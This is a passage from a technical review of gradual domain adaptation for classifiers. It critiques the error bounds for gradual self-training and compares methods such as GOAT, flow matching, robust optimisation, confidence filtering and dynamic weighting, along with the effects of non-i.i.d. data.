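| 6 | 10% | 0.315 | 22.5% | 0.50 |

Each newly misclassified input has moved a distance of 1.8, so the path length is always 1.8 times the added error. The loss grows linearly with the path length but exponentially with the number of steps. A bound containing $T\Delta$ is linear in $T$ only if $\Delta$ stays the same as $T$ grows, but in this example the average step keeps getting longer.

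Retraining never changes the classifier in this example, so the inequality for a frozen classifier applies throughout. The example therefore doesn't test whether the linear theorem holds when retraining does change the classifier.

### A proof step that removes the adaptation

The proof of the single-step claim first goes from the loss of $h'$ on $Q$ to its average loss on the batch, with true labels. It then replaces $h'$ with $h$, on the grounds that the two classifiers give the same output on every sampled input. Finally, it goes from the batch back to $Q$ and uses the frozen-classifier inequality to get from $Q$ to $P$.

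Retraining can leave every prediction on its own training batch unchanged, so that $h'$ and $h$ agree on every sampled input. This can happen when the old classifier's raw scores serve as the labels and the loss is zero only when the new score equals the old one, as with $|f(x)-h(x)|$. The old classifier then has zero training loss, and any other classifier with zero loss must give the same scores on the batch. Kumar and colleagues identified this problem with soft labels.

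The single-step claim is false with hard labels and the ramp loss, although Wang and colleagues describe hard labels as a small modification to the loss. In the earlier example without shift, where small groups of positives sit at 0 and 1, one round of self-training raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.099. The distance between $P$ and $Q$ is zero there and the data are unlimited, so the claim would require the loss to be the same before and after the round. The hidden constants make no difference because they multiply zero. The theorem also fails in this example, since its bound after one round would be 0.05.

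Even where the proof is valid, the theorem gives no reason to retrain. The bound for a frozen classifier depends on path length in the same way and has no sampling terms. In the weekly example, the frozen classifier's bound is 0.33 after 20 weeks. The bound for self-training is 0.54, using the same constant for the path length and a constant of 1 for the other terms. Self-training may still be the better method, as it was on the digits, but a larger upper bound can't show that.

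This criticism follows from the published steps of the proof. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, keeps the step in which the two classifiers agree on the whole batch.

### A bound for hard labels that isn't exponential

For hard labels and the ramp loss, we can still prove a bound that grows more slowly than exponentially by combining the frozen-classifier inequality with the argument Kumar and colleagues use when there is no shift. The following derivation is in neither of the original papers. It assumes unlimited unlabelled data, training that finds the exact minimum, and steps of at most $\Delta$ in $W_1$.

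The unlabelled loss $U$ is the ramp loss a classifier would have if all its predictions were correct. It starts at no more than $\alpha_0$, the initial true loss.

1. When the data shift, $U$ rises by at most $R\Delta$, because moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its contribution by at most $Rd$.
2. When the classifier retrains, $U$ doesn't rise. After the shift at step $t$ it is therefore at most $\alpha_0+Rt\Delta$.
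3. The shift adds at most $\sqrt{R^2+1}\,\Delta$ to the true loss.
4. Retraining adds at most the current value of $U$ to the true loss.

Adding up the increases over $T$ steps gives

$$\varepsilon_{P_T}(h_T)\;\le\;(T+1)\,\alpha_0+\sqrt{R^2+1}\;T\Delta+\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,R\Delta .$$

The loss can therefore grow at most with the square of the number of steps if $\Delta$ is fixed. In the weekly example, with unlimited data, the bounds are:

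| Week | Frozen classifier, from $W_1$ | Self-training, exponential theorem | Self-training, quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.12 | vacuous | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.16 | vacuous | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.18 | vacuous | vacuous |

The quadratic bound lasts until week 8 and the exponential one until week 3, but the quadratic bound is still worse than doing nothing. Finite batches also add sampling error to $U$ at every round, and its total contribution can grow with $T^2$ too.

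The bound also limits how fast the error can grow when retraining does change the classifier. If the steps differ in size, the shift terms sum to at most $\sqrt{R^2+1}+RT$ times the path length. The only other term is $(T+1)\,\alpha_0$, so the loss can't grow exponentially unless the path length does.

### The best number of steps

Wang and colleagues use their theorem to ask how many steps an operator should take between a given source and target. With the average step limited to $\Delta_{\max}$, they minimise

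$$T\Delta_{\max}+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}},
\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad
T^*=\left(\frac{1}{2\,(1+\Delta_{\max}\sqrt n)}\right)^{2/3}.$$

This value is never above 0.63, and in the weekly example it is 0.40. Since the number of steps can't be less than one, the sum is smallest at the fewest steps allowed. Wang and colleagues also require $T$ steps of size $\Delta_{\max}$ to cover the direct distance $D$ from source to target, so $T$ must be at least $D/\Delta_{\max}$. Unless the hidden constants are large, this condition always determines the number of steps that minimizes the sum.

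But the theorem gives no reason to limit the size of a step. Suppose the intermediate distributions lie along the shortest path, so that the path length is $D$ however many steps there are. With 10,000 inputs per step, the remaining terms add up to 0.020 for one step, 0.027 for two and 0.202 for twenty. The bound is therefore lowest for self-training directly on the target.

The constant on $1/\sqrt{nT}$ would have to be about 180 times the one on $T/\sqrt n$ to move the minimum to 20 steps. The logarithms for a three-layer network are more than large enough for this, but they also make the bound vacuous. The $1/\sqrt{nT}$ term appears only because the proof takes a detour through online learning. Without that detour, the bound increases with every step.

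The exponential theorem gives a better reason for an intermediate optimum, because it does limit the step size. In the weekly example, an input may move by 2 in total over the 20 weeks, and each step must be shorter than the margin of 1, so one or two rounds are too few for any guarantee. The bound is 216 times the starting loss for three equal rounds, 256 times for four, 411 times for five and about 8.6 million times for twenty. With a starting loss of 0.05, all of these bounds are too large to be useful as forecasts, but the lowest is at three rounds, which is an intermediate number.

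Wang and colleagues tested the effect of $T$ on four datasets and report that the target error first falls and then rises as $T$ increases. They used three batch sizes for each dataset and averaged over 20 runs. The datasets were rotating digits, the portraits, Cover Type, and digits whose pixel values rise gradually from the range $[0, 1]$ to $[1, 2]$. For the portraits, they started with 1,000 images from 1905 to 1930 and ended with images from 2010 to 2013.

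The result supports an intermediate optimum but doesn't identify its cause. Each extra step in these tests adds another $n$ unlabelled inputs, so a larger $T$ means both smaller shifts and more data, and either could explain the initial fall. When Kumar and colleagues doubled the number of rounds without adding data, accuracy changed little.

### Filling gaps with optimal transport

Sometimes an operator has only a few snapshots of the data, with large shifts between them. He and colleagues propose a method called GOAT (Generative Gradual Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport), which creates artificial distributions in the gaps:

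1. Pass the inputs from two neighbouring snapshots through the early layers of a neural network to get features.
2. Find the cheapest transport plan between the two sets of features. The plan pairs each feature vector $z_i$ from the earlier snapshot with one or more vectors $z_j$ from the later one.
3. For each pair, place new points at equal intervals on the straight line from $z_i$ to $z_j$. With three artificial distributions, these are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along.
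4. Apply gradual self-training to the real and artificial distributions in order.

Computing exact transport between two samples of size $n$ takes time of order $n^3\log n$. Adding a regularisation term reduces this to nearly $n^2$, but the resulting plan pairs almost every point in one sample with every point in the other, so He and colleagues discard its smallest entries.

The motivation for GOAT is the term $T\Delta$, the length of the path from source to target through the intermediate distributions. This length is smallest, and equals the direct distance from source to target, when the intermediate distributions lie along a shortest path. Moving the data in straight lines under the optimal transport plan produces such a path. But a single jump from source to target has the same length. Adding artificial distributions along the path therefore leaves $T\Delta$ unchanged and increases $T/\sqrt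 n$, so the theorem doesn't explain why GOAT should help. A more plausible explanation is that shorter steps leave more of the pseudo-labels correct.

The transport plan uses only features, whereas $\Delta$ is a distance between joint distributions. To connect them, He and colleagues assume that the same features always have the same label probabilities, and state that the joint distance then equals the distance between features. The earlier counterexample with inputs at $-0.01$ and $0.01$, where only the class proportions change, disproves that equality. A change in class proportions also forces the plan to pair some inputs from different classes, and the points between them have no clear label.

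He et al. compared gradual self-training with and without artificial distributions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, first without artificial distributions and then with four in each gap. The columns give the number of real intermediate distributions.

| Data | None | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 50.3 → 47.5 | 61.6 → 70.3 | 75.5 → 82.7 |
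| Digits with shifted pixel values | 40.5 → 79.1 | 67.6 → 90.3 | 77.4 → 91.3 |
| Portraits | 73.3 → 74.2 | 77.0 → 77.2 | 82.0 → 81.8 |
| Cover Type | 63.0 → 66.5 | 66.9 → 69.8 | 67.7 → 69.4 |

The gains are largest for shifted pixel values. This shift raises every pixel by the same amount, so a straight line between an image and its shifted copy follows the true change exactly. Rotation doesn't follow a straight line in pixel space, so the midpoint between an upright digit and a rotated one is a blend of the two images rather than a partly rotated digit. Interpolating between features instead of pixels reduces this problem, but with no real intermediate data, GOAT still does no better than direct self-training on the rotated digits.

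On the portraits, the differences in the table are within the reported uncertainty. Choosing the best number of artificial distributions per gap, from one to four, gives larger gains, such as 79.9% instead of 77.2% with two real intermediate distributions. He and colleagues use these best values for the portraits and the rotated digits when comparing GOAT with CoVi, another method that generates intermediate data. This favours GOAT somewhat, because an operator without target labels can't tell which setting is best. They suggest choosing the setting using target inputs with confident pseudo-labels, although these labels can be wrong.

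How inputs are paired matters. On the rotated digits with two real intermediate distributions, random pairs brought no meaningful gain over ordinary gradual self-training, while pairs chosen by optimal transport did almost as well as pairing each digit with its own rotated copy. Real data rarely have such copies, but in this test the source and target contain the same 50,000 images, which probably makes good pairs easier to find.

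Real intermediate data also helped more than artificial data. Going from two to four real distributions without GOAT raised accuracy on the rotated digits by 13.9 points, while using GOAT to fill the gaps between the original two raised it by 8.7. An operator with a batch from every week probably has little to gain from GOAT. GOAT also can't help prepare for next week, since it needs data from both ends of a gap.

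### Following the data with flows

Other methods learn a continuous movement of the data instead of using pseudo-labels. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (Sagawa and Hino, 2022) uses a continuous normalizing flow, a reversible transformation in which a neural network gives the speed and direction of each point at each moment. The flow carries target inputs back through the intermediate distributions to the source, and from there to a set of Gaussian clouds, one per class. The predicted class is the one whose cloud the input is most likely to end up in. The method trains the last part of the flow on labelled source data, and trains the earlier parts to move points close to real data from the preceding distribution.

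Sagawa and Hino also give an additive bound. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and there are $K$ distributions including the source, the target loss is at most the source loss plus

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sum_{t=2}^{K}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{*}\,\|\,p_{t-1}\big)},$$

where $p_t^{*}$ is the $t$-th input distribution after the flow has moved it back one step, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Better training can reduce these terms, whereas $\Delta$ is fixed by the data.

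The bound assumes that the correct label for a given input never changes, and the argument works only if this still holds after the flow has moved the inputs. Suppose two equally common classes form mirror-image clusters. A flow that carries each class onto the other's old position makes every divergence zero but gets every label wrong, so matching the input distributions isn't enough to guarantee correct labels.

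The method also takes a lot of computation, because the flow must carry each distribution back through all the earlier ones. For $K$ distributions this means solving $K(K+1)/2$ sets of equations, or 231 for a source and 20 weekly batches. Sagawa and Hino designed the method for cases with only one or two intermediate distributions and recommend ordinary gradual self-training when there are many small steps.

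The 2026 method of Huang and colleagues avoids solving such equations during training. It takes a feature vector $z_l$ from one distribution and $z_r$ from the next, picks a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and forms the point $z_t=(1-t)z_l+tz_r$. A network takes this point as input and learns to predict the displacement $z_r-z_l$. GOAT uses the same straight lines but stores generated points instead of learning the displacement.

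A low error in predicting displacements isn't strong evidence that the network has learned how the data drift. The network also receives $z_r$ as an input, and for any $t$ below 1 the displacement is exactly $(z_r-z_t)/(1-t)$. It could learn this formula without learning anything about the data. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the label check on moved source examples.

Huang and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent:

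| Method | Rotated digits | Shifted pixel values | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 83.8 | 74.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 |
| GOAT | 86.4 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 69.9 |
| Continuous normalizing flow | 62.6 | – | 84.6 | – |
| Flow matching (2026) | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |

The flow-matching method has the best score in every column of the table, but the rows don't all come from the same test. The figures for GOAT match the best results of He and colleagues, who rotated the digits by 45 degrees and used at most four real intermediate distributions. The digit score for self-training matches a 2020 run with a rotation of 60 degrees and many more batches. GOAT therefore seems only 2.6 points better than self-training on the digits, but in He and colleagues' tests its best result was 10.9 points higher than self-training's. On Cover Type, GOAT appears 3.6 points worse than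 self-training, although it was better with every number of real intermediate distributions that He and colleagues tried.

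## Judging error growth when the margin is unknown

To use the growth factor $2/(1-sR)$ that Kumar and colleagues derived for gradual self-training, an operator must know how the largest move $s$ compares with the margin $1/R$. The weekly example assumes values for both. For a real classifier, the operator must estimate the margin, and a modest error in that estimate can completely change the forecast.

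| $sR$ | Margin | Growth factor | Growth over four rounds | Growth factor if the true margin is 10% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10\,s$ | 2.2 | 24 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | $2\,s$ | 4 | 256 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | $1.1\,s$ | 20 | 160,000 | none |

A 10% mistake in the margin hardly matters if the margin is ten times the weekly move, but it removes the guarantee if the margin is only slightly larger than the move. Cases in between are sensitive too, because errors compound. For example, with a weekly move of 0.1, a starting loss of 0.001 and a perfect classifier available every week, the bound after three weeks is 0.22 if the margin is 0.15, but 1.7, which is vacuous, if the margin is 0.12. The starting loss cannot be used to detect the mistake, because it depends only on the scores and labels, not on $R$.

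### Why a deployed network has no known margin

For a linear classifier, $R$ is the length of the weight vector. For a deep network, finding the exact distance from an input to the boundary is NP-hard in general. A search for the smallest change that flips the prediction can miss it and overestimate the margin. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a safe value of $R$, but usually one far too large. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of at most 2, the product is 1,024, and the estimated margin is about 0.001, a hundredth of one week's movement in the example.

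Measuring distance between features is easier, but features have no fixed scale. In many networks, multiplying a layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes both the margin and the shift in feature space ten times as large. Their ratio stays the same as long as the operator measures both in the same features. Retraining, however, changes the features and can stretch some directions more than others, so a margin measured before retraining may not be comparable with a shift measured afterward.

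Even exact distances to the boundary wouldn't be enough to judge error growth. Real classes often overlap, so some inputs lie right at the boundary and the smallest distance is zero. The distances also change as the data move, as in the two-step example.

### Counting the inputs near the boundary

A shift can only spoil a correct prediction if the input lies close enough to the boundary to cross it. The forecast therefore doesn't need every input to be far from the boundary, as long as few are near it. Let $\phi(u)$ be the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within a distance $u$ of its boundary. If the class proportions stay fixed and no input within a class moves farther than $s$, the share of wrong pseudo-labels after the shift is at most

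$$\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\phi(s).$$

The function $\phi$ is the classifier's margin profile. A strict margin means that $\phi$ is zero up to some distance. A Tsybakov-type condition, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, is milder and only limits how fast the profile rises:

$$\phi(u)\le C\,u^{\kappa}.$$

Inputs can be spread evenly across the boundary when $\kappa=1$, but must thin out towards it when $\kappa$ is larger. Tsybakov's original condition uses label uncertainty instead of distance, limiting the share of inputs for which the probability of the label $+1$ is within $u$ of one half. The two versions agree if that probability changes at a steady rate with distance from the best boundary.

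To see how much the profile matters, take three classifiers that make no errors at the start and all have the ramp loss of 0.05 from the weekly example. They have $\kappa=1$, 2 and 3, with $C$ equal to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and all inputs that $\phi$ doesn't account for sit at the full margin of 1. The argument from ramp loss gives the same limit for each of them, 5.6% wrong pseudo-labels after one week. The profile gives much lower figures:

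| $\kappa$ | New errors if no input moves more than 0.1 | Wrong labels among 10,000 | New errors if only $W_1\le0.01$ holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 15 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 2 | 2.6% |

The last column gives the worst case when the operator knows only the average movement of the inputs. The most harmful shift with that average moves only the inputs nearest the boundary, each just far enough to cross it. For $\kappa=1$ this produces $\sqrt{2C\Delta}$ new errors, so a shift a quarter as large still produces half as many.

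The exponent also determines whether more frequent retraining helps. Suppose inputs move by up to 2 in total and the operator splits this into $k$ equal rounds. If each round of retraining restored the original profile and added no errors, the new errors would sum to at most $k\,C\,(2/k)^{\kappa}$. For $\kappa=1$, this bound is 20% for any number of rounds. For $\kappa=2$, it is 6% with 10 rounds and 3% with 20. With $\kappa$ below 1, extra rounds would make the bound worse. However, the assumption about retraining is strong, and it fails in the doubling example on the line.

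### Which changes in the data are plausible

A margin is only one of many ways to restrict the data. Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work with a set $\mathcal G$ of distributions that the operator considers possible, and assume that every $P_t$ belongs to it. They measure the distance between two distributions by how far inputs must move, plus a price $c$ for each changed label:

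$$D(P,Q)=\inf_\gamma\ \mathbb E_\gamma\big[\,\|x-x'\|+c\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}\big].$$

Their compatibility function $g$ limits the error of the best classifier when an adversary may replace $P$ with any distribution in $\mathcal G$ up to a distance $v$ away. For every $P$ in $\mathcal G$,

$$g(v)\;\ge\;\inf_h\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal G,\ D(P,Q)\le v}\mathrm{err}_Q(h).$$

At $v=0$ the adversary can do nothing, and $g(0)$ only has to be as large as the lowest achievable error on the hardest distribution in $\mathcal G$. If every distribution in $\mathcal G$ has wide gaps between the classes and the family of classifiers is rich enough, $g$ can stay at zero up to some positive distance.

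The algorithm uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a classifier for the worst distribution within a given distance of the data. With consecutive distributions at most $\Delta$ apart, it works as follows:

1. Choose $h_0$ to have the lowest worst-case error over all distributions in $\mathcal G$ within $\Delta$ of $P_0$. Call that error $e_0$. Since $P_1$ is one of these distributions, the error of $h_0$ on $P_1$ is at most $e_0$.
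2. At step $t$, pseudo-label the inputs from $P_t$ with $h_{t-1}$. At most a share $e_{t-1}$ of the labels is wrong, so the pseudo-labelled data are within $c\,e_{t-1}$ of $P_t$ and within $c\,e_{t-1}+\Delta$ of $P_{t+1}$.
3. Choose $h_t$ to have the lowest worst-case error over all distributions in $\mathcal G$ within $c\,e_{t-1}+\Delta$ of the pseudo-labelled data. Call that error $e_t$.

Each classifier is therefore ready for the next distribution before any of its data arrive, and the algorithm allows for more uncertainty after a round with more errors. Every distribution considered in line 3 is within $2c\,e_{t-1}+\Delta$ of $P_t$, which gives

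$$e_t\le g(2c\,e_{t-1}+\Delta).$$

How error grows now depends on the shape of $g$. If $g(v)=a+bv$, each step multiplies the old error by $2bc$ and adds $a+b\Delta$. With $a=0.01$, $c=1$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the limits are:

| Slope $b$ | Multiplier $2bc$ | After 5 weeks | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.62 | vacuous |

If the multiplier is below 1, the error never exceeds $(a+b\Delta)/(1-2bc)$, however long the sequence. If it is above 1, the upper bound on the error grows exponentially. Saberi and colleagues also classify the growth as exponential when the multiplier is exactly 1, but their recursion then adds the same amount at each step, so the bound grows linearly. If $g$ is zero up to a distance of at least $\Delta$, the error is zero at every step.

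A multiplier below 1 is hard to achieve. If $\mathcal G$ contained every distribution, the adversary could keep the inputs unchanged and flip the labels on a share $v/c$ of them. The slope would then be at least $1/c$ and the multiplier at least 2, the same minimum as in the exponential theorem. For the error to stay bounded, $\mathcal G$ must exclude enough distributions to cut that slope by more than half.

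Saberi and colleagues fully work out the case where $\mathcal G$ contains only pairs of Gaussian classes like those in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres at least $L$ from the origin. They bound the error by $e^{-L^2/(18\sigma^2)}$ for any number of steps, as long as each step is at most $L/3$. They call this close to the lowest achievable error, but the bound can be much higher. If the centres are exactly $L$ from the origin, the best classifier errs on 2.3% of inputs when $L=2\sigma$, while the bound is 80%. When $L=6\sigma$, the best classifier errs on about one input in a billion, while the bound is 13.5%. The proof also allows the learner to end up with the two classes swapped, and Saberi and colleagues suggest checking for this with a labelled input from the target.

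Without the restriction to Gaussians, $g$ has been shown to rise at least as fast as the square root of $v$. This fits the calculation above for $\kappa=1$, because Gaussian distributions always have some inputs at the boundary that an adversary can move.

They also consider a broader set of distributions, in which each class is spread out without gaps and moves almost as a rigid block. Under these and a few further conditions, the error stays on the order of the lowest achievable error plus the size of one step. The doubling example violates the rigid-block condition because groups of positives jump by 0.9 while most of their class does not move.

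In their experiments, Saberi and colleagues replace the search over $\mathcal G$ with two neural networks trained against each other. One alters the training images to raise the classifier's loss, with a penalty on how far it moves them, and the other learns to classify the altered images. On digits rotated in 15-degree steps up to 60 degrees, this method was 8 percentage points more accurate than gradual self-training at the last step. The altering network uses affine transformations, which include rotations, so the method had substantial knowledge of the shift built in. An operator who has to guess $\mathcal G$ may see a smaller gain, or none if the real shift lies outside it.

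### Filtering by confidence

Most self-training methods handle inputs near the boundary more simply, by dropping the pseudo-labels with the lowest confidence. *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, 2026) analyses this filter and bounds the excess target error, with separate terms for coverage, for the error rate of the accepted pseudo-labels, and for domain shift, sample size and regularisation. The coverage term accounts for the error added by rejecting inputs, which earlier bounds didn't separate from the error added by wrong labels.

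These invented figures for a batch of 10,000 show why the separation is useful:

| Share accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 200 | 2.2% |
| 70% | 100 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 60 | 1.2% |

The first 1,000 rejections remove 300 wrong labels, but the last 2,000 remove only 40. *CW-BASS v2* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, scores this trade-off for each class by adding the share of inputs that are accepted and wrong to a weight times the share rejected. In the table, accepting 90% of inputs is best with a weight of 0.1, and accepting 70% is best with a weight of 0.04. The paper estimates the wrong share from held-out labels and reports that choosing a separate threshold for each class in this way did not help.

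Heidarizadeh and colleagues also give a theoretical justification for percentile thresholds, which reject a chosen share of each batch instead of everything below a fixed confidence. In the two-step example, every score has shrunk from 1 to 1/3 after the first step, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject the whole batch, although every pseudo-label is still right. A percentile threshold would accept the same share as before. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) calls a fixed threshold insufficient for a sequence of domains and uses a threshold that follows the model's recent confidence.

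Their strongest claim is that, under mild conditions, both the coverage term and the pseudo-label error accumulate only logarithmically. If these terms add up over rounds, the average amount added per round must shrink towards zero as the sequence gets longer. In the standard case, the amount added falls as $1/t$. If the first week adds 0.05, the total after 20 weeks is then 0.18, while a constant 0.05 per week would add up to 1.

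Under steady drift, it is hard to make both rejections and accepted wrong labels fall in proportion to $1/t$. A filter that drops 10% of every batch would instead have to drop 10% in week 1, 5% in week 2 and 0.5% in week 20, with fewer wrong labels among the accepted inputs each time. But if the data keep moving by $s$ a week and the margin profile $\phi$ stays the same, up to a share $\phi(s)$ of inputs is newly at risk every week. The filter can reject these inputs or risk accepting wrong labels, and in the worst case the number rejected or mislabeled stays about the same from week to week. Under a Tsybakov-type condition with $\kappa=2$, the weekly move would have to fall to 22% of its original size by week 20 for $\phi(s)$ to follow the $1/t$ pattern. The domain-shift term is separate, so the whole bound could still grow linearly even if the other two terms grew logarithmically.

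The filter also works only if wrong labels have low confidence, and after a shift they may not. After a third step in the two-step example, any percentile filter still accepts a fixed fraction of the frozen classifier's labels, all of which are wrong. No input is near the current boundary, so the data fully satisfy a Tsybakov-type condition on distance from it. That condition is useful only if the current boundary is close to the right one.

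Filtering can raise the error rate. In the doubling example at step 5, 10% of the data are positives at 0.1 with correct pseudo-labels, and 12.5% are positives at $-0.8$ with wrong ones. An operator who starts rejecting the least confident 10% at this step removes exactly the inputs at 0.1. The error rate rises from 12.5% of all labels to 13.9% of those that remain.

Calibration, one of the assumptions that Heidarizadeh and colleagues mention, would exclude such cases. It means that labels with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The model would have to be calibrated on the new data, but *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023) identifies poor calibration in the target domain as a cause of error accumulation. Heidarizadeh and colleagues report that experiments on several gradual-adaptation benchmarks, with both real and generated intermediate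 domains, support their analysis. However, average accuracy on these benchmarks can't show how the filter behaves when a model is confidently wrong.

### Weighting old and new data

Another way to manage without a known margin is to move from one batch to the next more slowly. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* trains on pseudo-labelled inputs from two neighbouring domains at once, with the loss

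$$(1-\varrho)\,L_{\text{old}}+\varrho\,L_{\text{new}}.$$

The method raises the weight $\varrho$ from 0 to 1 in equal steps, then moves on to the next pair of domains. It also works in small batches, updating the model's parameters after labeling each batch and using them to label the next. The older inputs should have more reliable labels, which steadies the classifier while it adjusts to the newer ones.

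The paper reports these accuracies, in per cent:

| Data | Dynamic weighting | Next best method | Lead | Lead stated in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.6 | 87.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Shifted pixel values | 98.3 | 91.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Portraits | 87.1 | 86.1 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Cover Type | 74.2 | 73.5 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

Dynamic weighting's leads of 11.2 and 4.3 points were over GOAT, which ranked third on the digits and sixth on Cover Type. Huang and colleagues' flow-matching method has since scored within a point of dynamic weighting on the three image datasets and 1.9 points higher on Cover Type.

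The weighting seems to contribute little to these results. With four real intermediate domains and no extra weighting steps, the paper's baseline reached 96.9% on the rotated digits. The best number of weighting steps raised this to 97.6%, and the other settings left it at 96.9%. Weighting added at most 0.8 points on the portraits and 1.0 on Cover Type, and nothing on shifted pixel values. Most of the lead over gradual self-training, listed at 83.8% on the digits, must therefore come from something else, such as the network or the frequent updates.

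The paper compared ways of setting the weight $\varrho$ when only a source and a target are available. After four steps on the rotated digits, accuracy was 88.1% when $\varrho$ rose in equal increments, 86.1% when it was set randomly, and 84.1% when it was held at 0.5. These results support increasing $\varrho$ gradually, but another table in the paper gives only 83.6% for what appears to be the same setting as the 88.1%. This 4.5-point difference is larger than the 4.0-point gain over a constant weight.

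The paper also tested images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, that gradually worsened. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes, dynamic weighting had an average error of 15.5%, compared with 15.6% for the closest competitor and 28.1% for gradual self-training. On CIFAR-100-C, which has a hundred classes, the errors were 25.8%, 28.9% and 33.3%, respectively. Dynamic weighting thus clearly outperformed gradual self-training in both tests, but clearly outperformed the closest competitor only on CIFAR-100-C.

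### Estimating a margin profile from a few labels

An operator can estimate the useful part of a margin profile without measuring distances in input space, by expressing closeness to the boundary in weeks of drift. An input is one week from the boundary if a change as large as a typical week's drift can flip its prediction. Stanford AI Lab uses a similar notion in an explanation of self-training, where a regulariser checks whether a classifier predicts the same class for every example in an input's neighbourhood. Rescaling the features does not affect such a check.

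1. Draw a few hundred inputs at random from the latest batch and label them. Don't select them by confidence, because this would distort the counts.
2. Record which of them the current classifier gets wrong.
3. Make altered copies of each input that imitate one and two weeks of drift, for example by rotating or darkening an image. Old data can show which changes are typical and how large they are.
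4. Among the inputs that the classifier gets right, count those for which some altered copy changes the prediction.
5. Add these to the inputs that are already wrong. The total, with an interval around it, is the forecast of wrong pseudo-labels after one or two weeks.
6. Sort the sample by confidence and count how many of the current errors the filter would reject.
7. Repeat the procedure with fresh labels after each retraining, because both the boundary and the data will have moved.

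Suppose the operator labels 400 independent inputs and the classifier gets 20 wrong. One week of simulated drift flips 8 of the correct predictions, and two weeks flip 20, including those 8. The forecast for next week is therefore 28 wrong labels in 400, or 7%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 10%. If the operator waits two weeks before retraining, the forecast is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 13%. If no prediction had flipped, up to about 0.75% of all inputs could still be close enough to the boundary to flip within a week, which is 75 inputs in a batch of 10,000.

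A filter that rejects the least confident 10% would reject 40 of the 400 labels. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, it would catch about 2 of the 20 errors. Catching 12 would leave 8 wrong labels among the remaining 360, or 2.2%. If it catches only 2 or 3, the classifier is making most of its errors with high confidence, and the filter isn't worth using.

The altered copies cover only the kinds of drift the operator thought to imitate, so the forecast can miss a new kind of change entirely. It is also a weak guide to later weeks. With 8 flips after one week and 20 after two, the best estimate of the exponent $\kappa$ is 1.3, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.4. Since smaller steps reduce the total error only if $\kappa$ is above 1, a sample of 400 is too small to determine how often to retrain.

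## Correcting the predictions for data that are not i.i.d.

The reliability of an interval based on 400 labelled inputs depends on those inputs being independent. The bounds for self-training also assume that each week's 10,000 unlabelled inputs are independent, and the exponential bound further assumes fixed class proportions. Real streams often violate both assumptions, and sometimes the classifier itself changes the data it receives next.

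### How much a dependent batch is worth

Suppose a week's 10,000 inputs are video frames from 50 clips of 200 frames each. Frames from the same clip are nearly copies, so the batch may tell the operator little more than 50 independent frames would. To make this precise, one needs a measure of how quickly dependence fades. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, use the β-mixing coefficient

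$$\beta(a)=\sup_t\ \mathbb E\Big[\big\|P(Z_{t+a},Z_{t+a+1},\dots\mid Z_t,Z_{t-1},\dots)-P(Z_{t+a},Z_{t+a+1},\dots)\big\|_{TV}\Big],$$

where $Z_t$ is the $t$-th observation and TV stands for total variation. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the growth factor $2/(1-sR)$.) Imagine two people forecasting all the data from $a$ observations ahead onwards. One has seen the whole past and the other has seen none of it. $\beta(a)$ is the average distance between their forecasts, at the time when that distance is largest. It is zero for independent data, and a process is β-mixing if $\beta(a)$ falls to zero as $a$ grows.

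The independent-blocks argument turns this into a sample size:

1. Cut the batch into $2m$ consecutive blocks of $a$ inputs and look only at the odd-numbered blocks. A gap of $a$ inputs separates each from the next.
2. Pretend that these $m$ blocks are independent. This changes the probability of any event by at most $(m-1)\,\beta(a)$.
3. Apply the ordinary theory for independent data, but count each block as one observation, because its contents may be near-copies.
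4. Do the same with the even-numbered blocks. The average over the whole batch can only be far off if the average over one of the two halves is.

With blocks of 100, the 10,000 inputs form 100 blocks, so $m=50$. Replacing $n$ with $m$ raises $1/\sqrt n$ from 0.01 to about 0.14. In the linear bound for self-training, the sampling term $T/\sqrt n$ after 20 weeks rises from 0.2 to 2.8, and it passes 1 on its own in week 8. The exponential theorem is affected more, because its sampling term rises from 0.067 to 0.95 and makes the bound vacuous after one week.

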